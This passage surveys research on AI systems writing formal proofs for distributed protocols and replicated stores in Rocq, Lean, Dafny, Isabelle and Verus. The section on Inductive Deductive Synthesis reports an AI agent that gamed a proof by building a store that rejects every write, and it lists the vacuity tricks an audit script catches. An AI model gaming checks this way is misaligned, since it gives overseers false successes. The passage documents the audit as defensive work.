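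VeruSAGE-Bench is only indirect evidence about protocols, since none of its eight systems is a consensus protocol. It also leaves out tokenized state machines, the Verus feature for proving that threads cooperate correctly. The developer describes the cooperation as a transition system and divides its state into tokens that different threads own. *VerusWeave* (2026), a newer benchmark, covers this feature with 75 tasks on repairing proofs of concurrent code.

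### How far search gets without a language model

Some of the work AI does in these experiments is more tedious than difficult, and an ordinary search program, such as ProofSaX for Dafny, can do part of it. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos, 2026) explains why a solver can fail on a proof that looks trivial.

Their example is a library in which no patron may have more than one book. The safety property is "for every name, the person with that name has at most one book". Names are unlimited, so the solver can't try them all. It applies the statement to a particular name only when a certain expression, called a trigger, appears in the proof. Here the trigger is HasAtMostOneBook(s, name), where s is the state of the library. If this expression never appears in the proof for the right state and name, the proof fails even though the invariant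 is correct. The error message reports only that the property might not hold after a step.

ProofSaX repairs such proofs in two ways:

- It splits the proof into smaller cases, for instance one for borrowing a book and one for returning it, and sets aside those that the solver can already prove.
- For each remaining case, it tries adding triggers, calls to existing lemmas, or definitions that the developer had hidden from the solver. It starts with short expressions and moves on to longer ones.

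A cluster of ten machines can test 200 candidates at once. The result is an ordinary Dafny proof, so nobody has to trust ProofSaX.

To evaluate ProofSaX, Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos took finished proofs for 11 protocols and deleted one necessary annotation at a time. ProofSaX repaired 86 of the 103 broken proofs, taking between one minute and two hours for each. It repaired 27 of 31 for Paxos and 15 of 16 for two-phase commit, but only 1 of 7 for Raft's leader election. Most of the successful repairs involved calling a lemma or revealing a definition.

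ProofSaX did much worse when the researchers deleted all the annotations, proving only 8 of 49 lemmas. It doesn't try combinations of several lemma calls, because there are too many to search. A language model can propose a whole chain of lemmas from a rough argument for why the theorem is true, and Claude's Raft proof required many such chains.

None of these studies ran both ProofSaX and a current language model on the same 103 gaps, so it isn't clear which needs fewer resources for small repairs. A language model could also write the main argument and leave ProofSaX to search for the missing triggers.

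### A blockchain with dishonest miners

All of these protocol proofs assume that nodes follow the rules until they crash. Jones and Knottenbelt (2026) studied a protocol in which some participants are dishonest. They applied IsabeLLM, a tool that connects a language model to the proof assistant Isabelle, to a model of Bitcoin's proof-of-work consensus, in which computers called miners compete to add blocks to a chain.

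Miners sometimes add different blocks after the same one, so the blocks form a tree. Honest miners always extend the longest chain, while dishonest ones may add a block to any branch. The theorem is that all the longest chains contain the same blocks up to a certain depth n, so those blocks are settled.

The proof tracks the winning branch's lead over its rivals. An honest block increases the lead by 1, and a dishonest block reduces it by at most 1. Suppose the lead is 3. If two honest blocks and then four dishonest ones arrive, the lead is still at least 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and every longest chain goes through the same branch. If the four dishonest blocks came first, a rival branch could overtake it, and the honest miners would extend the rival. The model therefore allows a dishonest block only while the number of dishonest blocks so far is below the number of honest ones plus a fixed margin.

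People supplied the model and the statements of 16 non-trivial lemmas, including the theorem itself. For each lemma, IsabeLLM works as follows:

1. The language model writes a proof. The prompt includes the three most similar proofs from an earlier version of the project, in which at most two blocks could follow any block.
2. Isabelle checks the proof. If some lines fail, Sledgehammer, a tool that calls automatic provers, tries to repair them.
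3. Another tool, Nitpick, looks for counterexamples to the failed lines. In one case, the model was trying to prove that a tree is shorter than the tallest tree in a group. Nitpick pointed out that the tree could itself be the tallest.
4. The language model gets the remaining errors, the counterexamples and a list of the repairs so far, and tries again.

Jones and Knottenbelt tried each lemma ten times, with up to three rounds per attempt. 94.4% of attempts succeeded with DeepSeek R1T2 Chimera, an open model. NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron 3 Super reached 87.5% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 67.5%. An earlier version of IsabeLLM reached 76.3% with DeepSeek R1.

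Chimera succeeded at least seven times out of ten on every lemma. Since one valid proof of each lemma is enough, it could complete the whole proof. The earlier proofs probably helped a great deal, because the model could adapt their structure. Chimera sometimes failed on five lemmas, three of which had no counterpart in the earlier version.

However, this setting is much easier than that of most Byzantine protocols. Every miner sees the same tree at all times, so there are no delayed messages and a dishonest miner can't show different blocks to different miners. The limit on dishonest blocks is also built into the model, while a more realistic proof would have to derive it from the miners' computing power and the probabilities involved. The Rocq proof for Nakamoto-style proof of stake at least allows for message delays.

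PBFT and HotStuff are also harder because their safety proofs have to handle contradictory messages, signatures, quorums and changes of leader. Velisarios's PBFT proof has about 22,000 lines, compared with 395 for the Bitcoin model. The smaller protocols in Bythos would be a more manageable next test, since each needed only 10 to 20 lemmas.

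## Can AI build a distributed system together with its proof?

AI can do this for small systems that don't need consensus. In 2026 an AI system received only formal specifications of replicated key-value stores, which keep copies of a table of keys and values on several machines. It wrote the stores and proved them correct in Rocq, in about 6.9 hours and for $106 each on average.

Agarwal and colleagues published the method, Inductive Deductive Synthesis (IDS), in May 2026 and later revised it. Coding agents usually write a whole program and then try to prove it correct. By then they may have chosen a design that makes the proof very hard. IDS develops the code and the proof together, so the design can still be changed if the proof runs into trouble.

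### Code and proof grow together

The paper's simplest example is a counter. The specification asks for an initial state and two operations, inc and read, such that:

- read(init) = 0
- read(inc(s)) = read(s) + 1 for every state s

The agent chooses how to represent the count. Suppose it uses a list whose length is the count. The initial state is then the empty list, and read returns the length. The agent can leave the body of inc and the proof of the second property as holes, using Rocq's `Admitted` command. Rocq still checks everything else, including the proof that read(init) = 0. The agent then defines inc to add one element to the list, which makes the second property easy to prove.

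Rocq also accepts a hole in place of a proof of a false statement, so a partial file can pass the check even if it can't be completed. The agent finds this out when it tries to fill the hole. In another example, the agent had to write a function that tests whether every number in a list is below n. Its first version skipped any number that was too large and tested the rest. The code compiled but returned true for the list [5] and n = 3, so the proof failed. The agent then made the function return false as soon as it meets a number that is too large.

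With several replicas, the counter's second property becomes read-your-writes: a client that increments the counter and then reads it must see its own increments. Suppose Ann has incremented it twice and Ben once, and a replica has received one increment from each. The replica's total is 2, but it would also be 2 if both increments were Ann's, so the replica needs a separate count for each client. Ann's read request includes the number of increments she has made, and the replica must not answer until its count for her reaches that number.

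### Replacing a design that can't be proved

One agent in IDS builds the system and its proof. At each step, it adds a definition, proves a lemma, or splits a lemma into smaller ones that it leaves unproved for now. Rocq checks the file after every step. If a step fails, the agent tries another tactic or returns to an earlier version.

A coordinating program tracks whether the number of holes is falling. If the builder is stuck, the program calls a second agent, which has two roles. As a proposer, it suggests helper lemmas for the current design. As a reloader, it reads the record of failed designs and writes a plan for a different one, which a new builder then follows.

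IDS needed both roles for its best-known test case, a specification from *Chapar*. *Chapar* (Lesani, Bell and Chlipala, 2016) verified replicated stores that are causally consistent, meaning that a replica never shows an update without the updates it depends on. If Alice uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, anyone who sees the message must also be able to see the photo, even if the network delivers the message first. A replica therefore holds an update back until it has applied everything the update depends on.

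Lesani and colleagues define causal consistency with an abstract store that records the dependencies of every write. A real store is correct if clients can observe only sequences of reads and writes that the abstract store allows. Lesani's team proved this by hand for two stores from the literature. Agarwal and colleagues estimate the effort at 9 to 12 months.

IDS's first design for this specification kept each replica's data as one large object. The central lemma, that a replica has already seen everything an incoming update depends on, then had to cover all messages and replicas at once, and the builder couldn't split it. The reloader switched to a separate entry for each key, which recorded who wrote the value, when, and what it depends on. The proposer could then divide the lemma into smaller ones about single messages, entries and clocks. The result has 100 lines of code and 2,937 lines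 of proof, and it took 10 hours and cost $148.

Agarwal and colleagues call this roughly 200 times faster than the experts. The comparison favors IDS, because Lesani and colleagues also had to work out the specification and a proof method. Their proofs have been public for years, so the language model's training data may include them. But the same model failed at this task without IDS, and the store IDS produced has a different design from both published ones.

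### Results on seven specifications

Agarwal and colleagues wrote the other six specifications new, with an expert, in a few days. They ran each method three times on each specification. IDS used GPT-5.4, the same model as Codex, for most of its work, and Claude Code used Opus 4.6.

| Guarantee | IDS | Codex | Claude Code | IDS's time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2 h, $52 |
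| Monotonic writes: replicas apply a client's writes in order | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3 h, $58 |
| Both of the above | 3/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 5 h, $93 |
| Monotonic reads: a client never sees older data than before | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 7 h, $102 |
| Causal consistency (Chapar) | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 10 h, $148 |
| Causal consistency (new version) | 2/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 11 h, $155 |
| Causal consistency for chosen topics only | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 10 h, $136 |

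Counting a specification as solved if at least two runs succeed, IDS solved all seven and the two coding agents solved two each.

Writing the proof is hard even when the code is already written. When Claude Code was given IDS's finished code and asked only for the proof, it solved four specifications, but none of the three about causal consistency. Writing correct code without a proof is hard too. For each of four guarantees, Codex wrote 100 versions and picked the best. Even with the formal specification, only its read-your-writes store was provably correct.

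Agarwal and colleagues also removed parts of IDS one at a time. Adding up their results over all 21 runs gives:

| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full IDS | 20 |
| Without general advice on writing proofs | 19 |
| Without the reloader | 8 |
| Without the audit (described below) | 7 |
| Without the proposer | 5 |
| Code first, then proof | 4 |
| Rocq only accepts or rejects, with no error details | 1 |

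Rocq's detailed error messages matter most because, unlike a bare rejection, they show the agent which goal remains and which facts it can use.

### What the audit caught

An agent may cheat to finish a proof. In one run on the new causal consistency specification, the agent wrote a store whose replicas reject every write. Such a store never applies writes in the wrong order, so the theorem was true and Rocq accepted the proof.

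IDS therefore runs an audit on every finished proof. The audit is an ordinary script with no language model. It checks that the file has no holes or added axioms, that it compiles from scratch, and that the specification is unchanged. It also looks for five ways of making the theorem vacuous:

- writing always returns a fixed result that the specification accepts
- replicas allow every read without checking anything
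- replicas refuse every write
- updates discard their data and reset the replica to its initial state
- the main theorem covers an empty set of cases

If a proof fails the audit, IDS goes back to work on the design.

With the audit, 20 of the 21 runs produced a genuine proof, and the other ran out of budget. Without the audit, only 7 runs produced a genuine proof. These included all three read-your-writes runs, but none of the runs on monotonic reads or the two new causal consistency specifications, so the audit seems to matter more as the task gets harder.

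Claude Code on its own also produced seven genuine proofs, so much of IDS's advantage depends on rejecting false successes and making the agents continue.

The script checks for tricks that Agarwal and colleagues have already seen, so it could miss a new one. But the code in each finished store is only 76 to 126 lines long, so a person can read it and spot a store that rejects every write, without reading thousands of lines of proof.

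### How fast the stores are

IDS measures the speed of its stores on a small cluster and uses the results to choose between designs. Its Chapar store handled up to three times as many operations per second as Chapar's hand-verified vector-clock store, which counts the updates received from each node.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute nearly all of this gap to message size. A write takes about 39.6 bytes in IDS's store and 44.8 in the vector-clock store. They estimate that each extra byte adds 18 microseconds, but they fitted this number to the difference between the same two stores, so it doesn't independently confirm the explanation.

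For the new specifications, IDS's stores ranged from about as fast as the experts' reference versions to 1.4 times as fast. In two cases the reference didn't finish. But the references are easy to beat because they store the data as a function, and every write wraps another layer around it, so reads get slower as writes accumulate. IDS's prompt warned against this design. The paper doesn't compare IDS's stores with production databases.

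### What the specifications leave out

Chapar's network can reorder and lose messages, but it delivers each message at most once. Nodes can crash and later continue with their memory intact. The six new specifications also describe the network as a collection of messages in transit, which can arrive in any order.

None of the seven requires consensus. Replicas accept writes without a vote and may show different values for a while. Causal consistency is popular partly because a store can provide it during a network split, when a consensus protocol may have to stop. There are no Byzantine nodes either, since every message comes from the store's own code. The main theorem is about safety, so it doesn't guarantee that a write ever reaches the other replicas. The specifications also leave out recovery from faults and adding or removing nodes.

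The read-your-writes specification, at least as printed in the paper, has a more basic problem. It requires a replica to check that it is up to date only if the value it stores came from the client that is asking. Suppose Ann writes a value and then reads the same key from a replica that her write hasn't reached. If the replica still has the initial value, which didn't come from Ann, it may return that value. Ann then doesn't see her own write, even though the store satisfies the printed specification.

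IDS has also rebuilt one older distributed system, the lock service from IronFleet. Agarwal and colleagues deleted all its code and proofs, and IDS regenerated all 15 files in Dafny from the original specification. They leave IronFleet's Paxos library, which does solve consensus, to future work.

### Can AI discover new protocols?

A specification of consensus doesn't explain how to reach it, so an AI that starts from the specification has to find a protocol as well as a proof. A much easier task is to complete a protocol that has a few expressions missing. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) tested this on 171 incomplete TLA+ models of seven protocols, including two versions of Raft. PolySemist, a search program without a language model, completed 140. GPT-5 completed 136 with one attempt at each, and a smaller open model, Qwen, completed 102 with repeated attempts.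 At least one of the three solved 157, so using them together would make sense. A model checker tested the answers only for fixed numbers of nodes.

In *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026), Hui, Lu and colleagues started without a protocol. Their program, GGMS, receives the correctness properties, the number of processes and rounds, and the number of crashes to tolerate. The network is synchronous. In each round, every process broadcasts its state and then chooses a new one based on what it received.

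A protocol is then a table that gives the next state for every possible input. Suppose there are three processes, three rounds and two possible states. A process's input consists of the round, its own state, and what it received from each of the other two processes, which is either one of the two states or nothing. That makes 3 × 2 × 3² = 54 inputs. Each input can lead to either state, so there are 2⁵⁴ possible tables, or about 18 million billion.

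GGMS searches possible protocols using tree search like AlphaZero's. One player chooses the protocol's moves, while an opponent chooses the starting values and which messages are lost. A neural network learns from the results. But a protocol has to work against every possible opponent, and ordinary tree search often fails because it mixes incompatible protocols. Internal state a may mean "I favour 0" in one correct protocol and "I favour 1" in another, so a table that combines entries from both doesn't work.

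GGMS deals with this by fixing one uncertain entry and continuing to learn. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another value. It also starts with easy cases, in which messages get lost only in the last round. A checker then runs the protocol on every combination of starting values and crashes, and GGMS trains again on any that fail.

For consensus, GGMS rediscovered protocols similar to FloodSet. With four processes and up to two crashes, it succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for ordinary tree search. It also handled three crashes, but took about 56 hours on average.

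The other problem was atomic commit, in which every process must abort if any process wants to. For one crash, GGMS found this protocol:

1. Each process broadcasts whether it wants to commit. A process moves to state a if it hears "commit" from everyone, and otherwise to state b.
2. Each process broadcasts its state. It commits if every state it receives is a, ignoring lost messages, and otherwise aborts.

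Suppose all three processes vote to commit, but C crashes in round 1 after its message reaches A but not B. A moves to state a and B to state b. In round 2, both see B's state, so both abort. If C crashes in round 2 instead, all three are already in state a, so A and B both commit.

Hui and colleagues believe this protocol is new, although they describe it as a modification of FloodSet. Their suggestion that the problem had no known solutions is less clearly right. Nancy Lynch's 1996 textbook *Distributed Algorithms*, which they cite for FloodSet, already discusses commit protocols for synchronous networks with crashes.

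The guarantee covers only the number of processes that GGMS was given, and Hui and colleagues expect the method to handle up to perhaps 8 to 10. People would have to generalize the table and prove the result for any number of processes. That is easy here, because FloodSet's argument about a round without crashes still works, but it could be much harder for a protocol like Paxos. GGMS also can't handle Byzantine nodes or asynchronous networks.

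Hui and colleagues gave the same two problems to GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Both immediately answered the consensus problem with FloodSet, evidently from their training data. On atomic commit, each model sometimes produced a correct protocol on the first attempt and sometimes needed several, with a person checking the answers and supplying counterexamples. Hui and colleagues conclude that language models still need help with verification and exploration. But a model checker could supply the counterexamples automatically, and for problems this small, combining it with a language model might well be quicker than a search that takes hours or days.

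## Can AI prove liveness?

AI can prove liveness, at least when people decide what the theorem should be. *Dugong* (Danezis, Kokoris-Kogias and Sonnino, 2026) presents Lean proofs of safety and liveness for 12 consensus protocols, five of which tolerate Byzantine nodes under partial synchrony. AI agents wrote most of the proofs.

Most other AI work on protocol proofs is about safety. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) includes distributed protocols among its tests, but the task there is to prove inductive invariants. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes AI-GREEMENT, an AI system that looks for flaws in consensus protocols. Its designers also want it to write Lean proofs, but these would prove safety properties that experts define in advance.

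### Anvil: controllers that eventually finish

Kubernetes, which runs applications on clusters of machines, relies on programs called controllers. A controller compares the cluster's current state with the state users want and corrects any differences. To set up the coordination service ZooKeeper, for example, a controller creates a network service, then a configuration, then three replicas.

Suppose the controller crashes after creating the network service. When it restarts, a buggy controller finds the service, treats the configuration as already created, and never creates it. This violates no safety property, but ZooKeeper never starts.

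Sun, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Anvil*, present a Rust framework for ruling out such bugs. Each controller has to satisfy the formula

∀ d. □desire(d) ⇝ □match(d).

Here d describes a desired state, □ means "from now on", and P ⇝ Q ("P leads to Q") means that whenever P holds, Q holds then or later. The formula requires the cluster to eventually match the desired state and stay that way, but only if users stop changing that state.

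Anvil's proofs run in Verus, which has no built-in temporal logic. Anvil therefore represents an execution as a function from the numbers 0, 1, 2, … to states. "Always P" becomes "for every i, P holds in state i", and "eventually P" becomes "there is an i such that P holds in state i".

Most of the proof is a chain of "leads to" steps. Part of the chain for ZooKeeper might look like this:

1. A request to create the configuration is waiting ⇝ the configuration exists and a reply is on its way.
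2. A reply is on its way ⇝ the controller has received it and moved on to the replicas.
3. The controller has moved on to the replicas ⇝ the cluster matches the desired state.

Each basic step typically uses a rule called WF1. To prove P ⇝ Q, the developer picks an action A and shows that:

- if A happens while P holds, Q holds afterwards
- P stays true until A happens
- if A stays possible, it eventually happens.

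In step 1, A is the Kubernetes server handling the request. The first two conditions concern single transitions of the system, so a solver can check them much as it would in a safety proof. The third is weak fairness, which Anvil assumes. In step 2, the second condition fails if the controller crashes while waiting for the reply. Anvil's proofs therefore show separately that the environment eventually becomes stable and apply the chain from that point. Ordinary induction then shows that the cluster stays in the desired state.

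Sun and colleagues verified three controllers by hand. The one for ZooKeeper took about two person-months and 8,352 lines of proof for 1,134 lines of code. The other two took about two person-weeks because the team could reuse its proof strategy. Verification also exposed four deep bugs.

### How agents did on Anvil's proofs

VeruSAGE-Bench, the benchmark of Rust verification tasks, takes 167 of its 849 tasks from Anvil. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE*, give these results for four models:

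| Model | Library (104 tasks) | Controller (63 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 48% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 37% |

All 104 library tasks are supporting lemmas about temporal logic or general data types, and none shows that a particular system makes progress. The 63 controller tasks come from a newer Anvil controller, and the results don't separate liveness steps from invariants. The 37% is therefore not a success rate for liveness.

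Something other than temporal reasoning may have made the controller tasks hard. On the tasks Sonnet 4.5 failed, the human proof often relied on an inductive invariant, which is a safety property. The controller tasks also average about 4,000 lines each, compared with 84 for the library tasks.

### Hundreds of liveness proofs from TLA+ models

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) provides much more direct evidence. It takes 16,459 pairs of a TLA+ specification and a property from public code repositories and translates as many as possible into Verus, using a temporal-logic library based on Anvil's. A rule-based translator produced 5,160 usable tasks, and Claude Opus proved 3,094 of them.

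One agent writes each proof and another reviews it, while scripts reject proofs that change the task or assume what they should prove. On one liveness task, the first agent was going to write out nearly the same WF1 argument about 15 times. The reviewer told it to prove one general lemma instead, and it did.

Opus proved 304 of the 809 liveness properties (38%) and 2,245 of the 3,440 ordinary invariants (65%). The difference in difficulty may be smaller than these rates suggest, because a larger share of the liveness properties may be false. A property can be false because a specification leaves out an assumption that its author took for granted, and Strelbytska and colleagues can't reliably tell false properties from hard ones.

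They then tested 11 models on 40 tasks that they knew to be provable. Each model had three tries per task, with up to ten checks by Verus in each. The table shows the eight best models:

| Model | Other properties solved (of 30) | Liveness solved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 30 | 10 |
| Grok 4.5 | 28 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 6 |
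| GPT-5.6 Terra | 26 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 24 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 | 2 |

Liveness was the hardest category overall, but Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Grok 4.5 all had perfect scores on it. Opus 5's score is weaker evidence of ability because the tasks all came from those that Claude Opus had already proved, though this doesn't explain the other two models' scores. The sample is also small, with ten tasks from eight specifications, and a typical task is much simpler than a proof of Byzantine consensus.

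### Byzantine consensus in Lean

The protocols in *Dugong* organize data as a directed acyclic graph. In every round, each node proposes a block that refers to blocks from the previous round, and these references also count as votes. Each round has one or more slots, each with a leader. When nodes commit a leader's block, they also deliver all earlier blocks it refers to, directly or indirectly. They deliver slots in order, so one undecided slot holds up all later slots.

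Danezis and colleagues describe one algorithm with adjustable parameters. Different settings reproduce eight published protocols, including Mysticeti (which the Sui blockchain uses), and yield four new ones. The liveness theorem is that every honest node eventually delivers every block that an honest node proposes. LiDO's theorem for Jolteon is weaker, because a system can satisfy it while passing over a particular request forever.

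For protocols under partial synchrony, the argument goes roughly as follows. Let W be the number of rounds a decision takes (three for Mysticeti).

1. Once the network has stabilized, an honest leader's block reaches all honest nodes before they time out. They vote for it and commit it.
2. A faulty leader can split the vote and leave its slot undecided. To settle it, nodes look at least W rounds ahead for the first slot that they haven't skipped. If they have committed a block there, the votes in that block's history settle the earlier slot.
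3. If W rounds in a row start with an honest leader, nodes can work backwards from them and settle every earlier slot.
4. An honest node's new block refers, directly or indirectly, to every earlier block the node holds. Later committed blocks therefore bring every honest block with them.

When nodes take turns to lead, step 3 needs only a counting argument. Suppose k of the n nodes are faulty. The faulty nodes divide the rotation into at most k stretches of honest leaders. If every stretch had at most W − 1 leaders, there would be at most k + k(W − 1) = kW nodes in total. Mysticeti has n = 3f + 1 nodes, of which at most f are faulty, and W = 3. Since 3f + 1 > 3f, at least one stretch has at least three honest leaders.

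*Barnacle* (Danezis, de Angeli and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, uses the same idea. It lets the number of leaders per round change while the protocol runs. The usual proof needs a run in which every leader is honest, which may not exist when each round has several leaders. The new proof considers only the first leader of each round and gives a commit gap of n + W − 1 rounds, or six for Mysticeti with four nodes. The team proved this in Lean for four protocols, including Mysticeti.

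The asynchronous protocols in *Dugong* need a different argument, because message delays have no limit. Nodes choose each leader with a shared random coin after the votes are in, so an adversary can't target the leader in advance. If at least s of the n possible leaders would succeed, the chance that a slot is still undecided after M attempts is at most (1 − s/n)ᴹ. This bound approaches zero as M grows. With n = 4 and s = 1, it is about 6% after ten attempts.

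The whole development has about 125,000 lines of Lean, of which 40,000 are concrete executions that test the definitions. People reviewed the definitions and theorem statements. The work exposed gaps in published proofs, such as a missing tie-breaking rule in the BlueBottle protocol.

It is unclear how many of the ideas came from the agents, since the eight published protocols already had proofs on paper and Qiu and colleagues had verified Mysticeti's liveness in Rocq. Still, adapting those arguments to one general algorithm in another proof assistant takes far more than copying. The main limitation is that the proofs cover a model. Danezis and colleagues also wrote the protocols in Rust, but no proof connects the Rust code to the Lean model. Leung and colleagues had begun to verify liveness for executable PBFT code, though people wrote those proofs.

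### Is choosing a measure the hard part?

No general method finds a falling measure for every system. The same problem arises for ordinary loops, where the measure is called a ranking function. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give this example:

while x > 0: x := x − y; y := y + 1

Starting from x = 3 and y = −2, x takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 0. It rises at first, so x alone can't be the measure, and no other linear formula in x and y works for all starting values. A pair does work. Its first number is 1 − y while y ≤ 0 and 0 afterwards, and its second is x:

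(3, 3), (2, 5), (1, 6), (0, 6), (0, 5), (0, 3)

At each pass, either the first number falls or it stays the same and the second falls.

RAINFALL, a system by Li and colleagues, has a language model propose a measure and a verifier check it. If the check fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, RAINFALL proved that 333 of 358 C programs terminate. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of a 2026 verification competition, proved 311. Combining RAINFALL with PROTON's symbolic part raised the total to 346.

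These programs have a single loop and no network, so the result doesn't show that AI can find a measure for a new consensus protocol. But many consensus proofs use a familiar measure, such as the number of rounds until a suitable run of honest leaders, so finding one doesn't look like a general barrier to proving liveness.

### Timing and fairness assumptions

Bondarev and colleagues argue that liveness proofs are scarce mainly because they depend on assumptions about timeouts, message delivery and fairness. Someone has to choose these assumptions, and an AI has to use them correctly.

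In the TLA-Verus tests, weaker models struggled with liveness proofs. Across both translations of the 40 tasks, models failed 45% of their attempts at liveness tasks, counting all three tries as one attempt, compared with 30–33% for the other categories. Each task was solved by at least two models, so the stated assumptions were sufficient. Some of the difficulty was specific to Verus. The last error concerned triggers, the solver hints that ProofSaX searches for, in 24% of failed liveness tries, compared with 6–11% for other properties.

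An AI can prove a liveness theorem without considering whether its assumptions suit a real network, and these tests don't measure whether it can choose suitable ones. The proofs for Mysticeti assume that nodes wait for a leader longer than any message takes. In one of the Dugong team's simulations, nodes waited 160 milliseconds while messages took up to 720. With four of 46 nodes crashed, Mysticeti committed no leader's block in two minutes, although it can tolerate 15 faults. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the simulation violated its assumption. Danezis and colleagues explain in *Barnacle* that real deployments deliberately choose short timeouts, 200 milliseconds in Sui's case, because waiting for the worst possible delay would slow down every round.

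### Learning without finite counterexamples

A counterexample to liveness is infinite, so a verifier can't give the AI a short execution that ends in a violation. But the AI doesn't have to work on the liveness property directly. Once someone has proposed a measure or a chain of steps, much of a liveness proof consists of safety checks with finite counterexamples. RAINFALL, for example, turns "the measure falls on every pass" into an assertion, which is violated by any single pass on which the measure doesn't fall. A single step can likewise violate either of the first two conditions of WF1.

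There is good reason to expect existing AI methods for safety to carry over to liveness, because a protocol's liveness property can be converted into a safety property. One could then give that safety property to IC3Syn, which finds invariants with a language model. There appears to be no published test of this combination. It could be difficult because the usual conversion saves a copy of an earlier state, and the invariant then has to relate the current state to that copy.

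Finite counterexamples also leave some doubt about what went wrong. If a measure fails to decrease, the measure may be wrong even though the protocol always makes progress. Inductive invariants have the same ambiguity, but AI has often worked around it in that case.

Verus reports which assertion failed but gives no counterexample, which is one reason Strelbytska and colleagues added a reviewing agent. In one case, the first agent reported that a Raft-like specification allowed two leaders in the same term, and gave a ten-step execution as evidence. The reviewer found that the first step was impossible. With three or more nodes, a mistake in the specification prevented any step, so no node could ever become leader. The agent then proved agreement, which was true only because the protocol could not take a step. The specification also listed a false liveness property, that some node eventually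 becomes leader, and trying to prove it could have exposed the mistake.

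## What can still be wrong when the proof checks?

A verified system can still crash, lose data or give wrong answers, because a proof only shows that the system meets its specification under certain assumptions. The trusted base is everything else that has to be right, including the specification, the assumptions about the network and cryptography, any facts people copy between tools, the unverified code around the system, and the tools that check the proof.

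### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet's Paxos library, Verdi's Raft and Chapar's causally consistent stores. They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran the servers while a testing tool duplicated and reordered packets, cut disk writes short and made system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs:

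| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code and its runtime | 0 | 8 | 3 |

None of the bugs was in the logic of a protocol, although the team spent more than eight months looking for such bugs. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including etcd and ZooKeeper, contained 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, but the result is good evidence that the proofs prevented protocol bugs.

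### A specification that allows too much

A network can duplicate a client's request, and a client may resend one if it gets no reply. A server has to recognize repeats, or a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's code recognized them, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues turned this feature off by changing seven lines, and the code still passed verification. They also proved in Dafny that, under the specification, a single operation could leave a counter at any value.

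IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this, that their definition of linearizability doesn't cover repeated requests, and that the application can filter them out. This design is defensible, but anyone who assumes the library handles repeats could build a faulty application on it.

The bug in Chapar's specification was in a sample client meant to check that anyone who can see a post can also see the photo uploaded before it. The check tested whether the post was empty, when it should have tested the photo. Because the check ran only when the post read "Uploaded", it could never fail.

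In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, Feng and Sergey (2026) found that about 10% of the specifications they tested from two leading Lean benchmarks accept wrong answers. In one task, a function must return the last position of an element in a sorted list, or −1 if the element is absent. The specification has no condition on results below −1, so a function that always returns −2 satisfies it.

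### Assumptions about the network and signatures

Chapar's proof assumes that the network delivers each message at most once. But its servers sent updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose and duplicate packets. Fonseca and colleagues constructed this example:

1. Client A sets a key to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers A's first update again, and client C's server changes the first key back to "NA".
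4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key, but "NA" under the first.

C can see the reply but not the request that caused it, which violates causal consistency. The proof is valid, but it relies on a false assumption. Verdi's sequence-numbering transformer makes that assumption unnecessary.

Byzantine proofs that treat signatures as an abstraction have a similar gap, and would miss errors like the PBFT signature bug.

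### Facts copied from one tool to another

The mismatch between Rabia's Ivy and Rocq proofs arose when its developers copied facts from one tool to the other. Sergey describes their argument in three steps:

1. Ivy checks that a set of properties, Inv₁, is inductive.
2. The developers restate Inv₁ in Rocq as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof.
3. They prove in Rocq that ∀ s. Inv₁(s) → Inv₂(s), where Inv₂ is the additional properties.

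Ivy had proved that Inv₁ holds in every reachable state, and Rocq had proved that Inv₁′, its version of Inv₁, implies Inv₂. If the two versions matched, the two proofs would together show that Inv₂ holds in every reachable state too. But one of the properties in Rocq didn't match its Ivy original, and nobody had proved Inv₁′. Each tool correctly reported success, but neither could compare the two versions.

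Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues discovered the mismatch when they redid both parts in Veil, which doesn't need a second copy. They had translated the invariants from Ivy, so when they tried to use one as the Rocq proof had, Lean rejected the step. They fixed the discrepancy and proved all the additional properties, so the mistake was in the proof, not in Rabia.

TLAPS translates its proof obligations into the languages of other provers, and Pîrlea and colleagues point out that users have to trust this translation.

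### Unverified code around the system

Fonseca and colleagues call the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk the shim layer, and they attribute 11 of the 16 bugs to it. Nine of the 11 could make servers crash or hang. Three examples from Verdi are:

- To save a snapshot of its data, a server erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash in between lost data.
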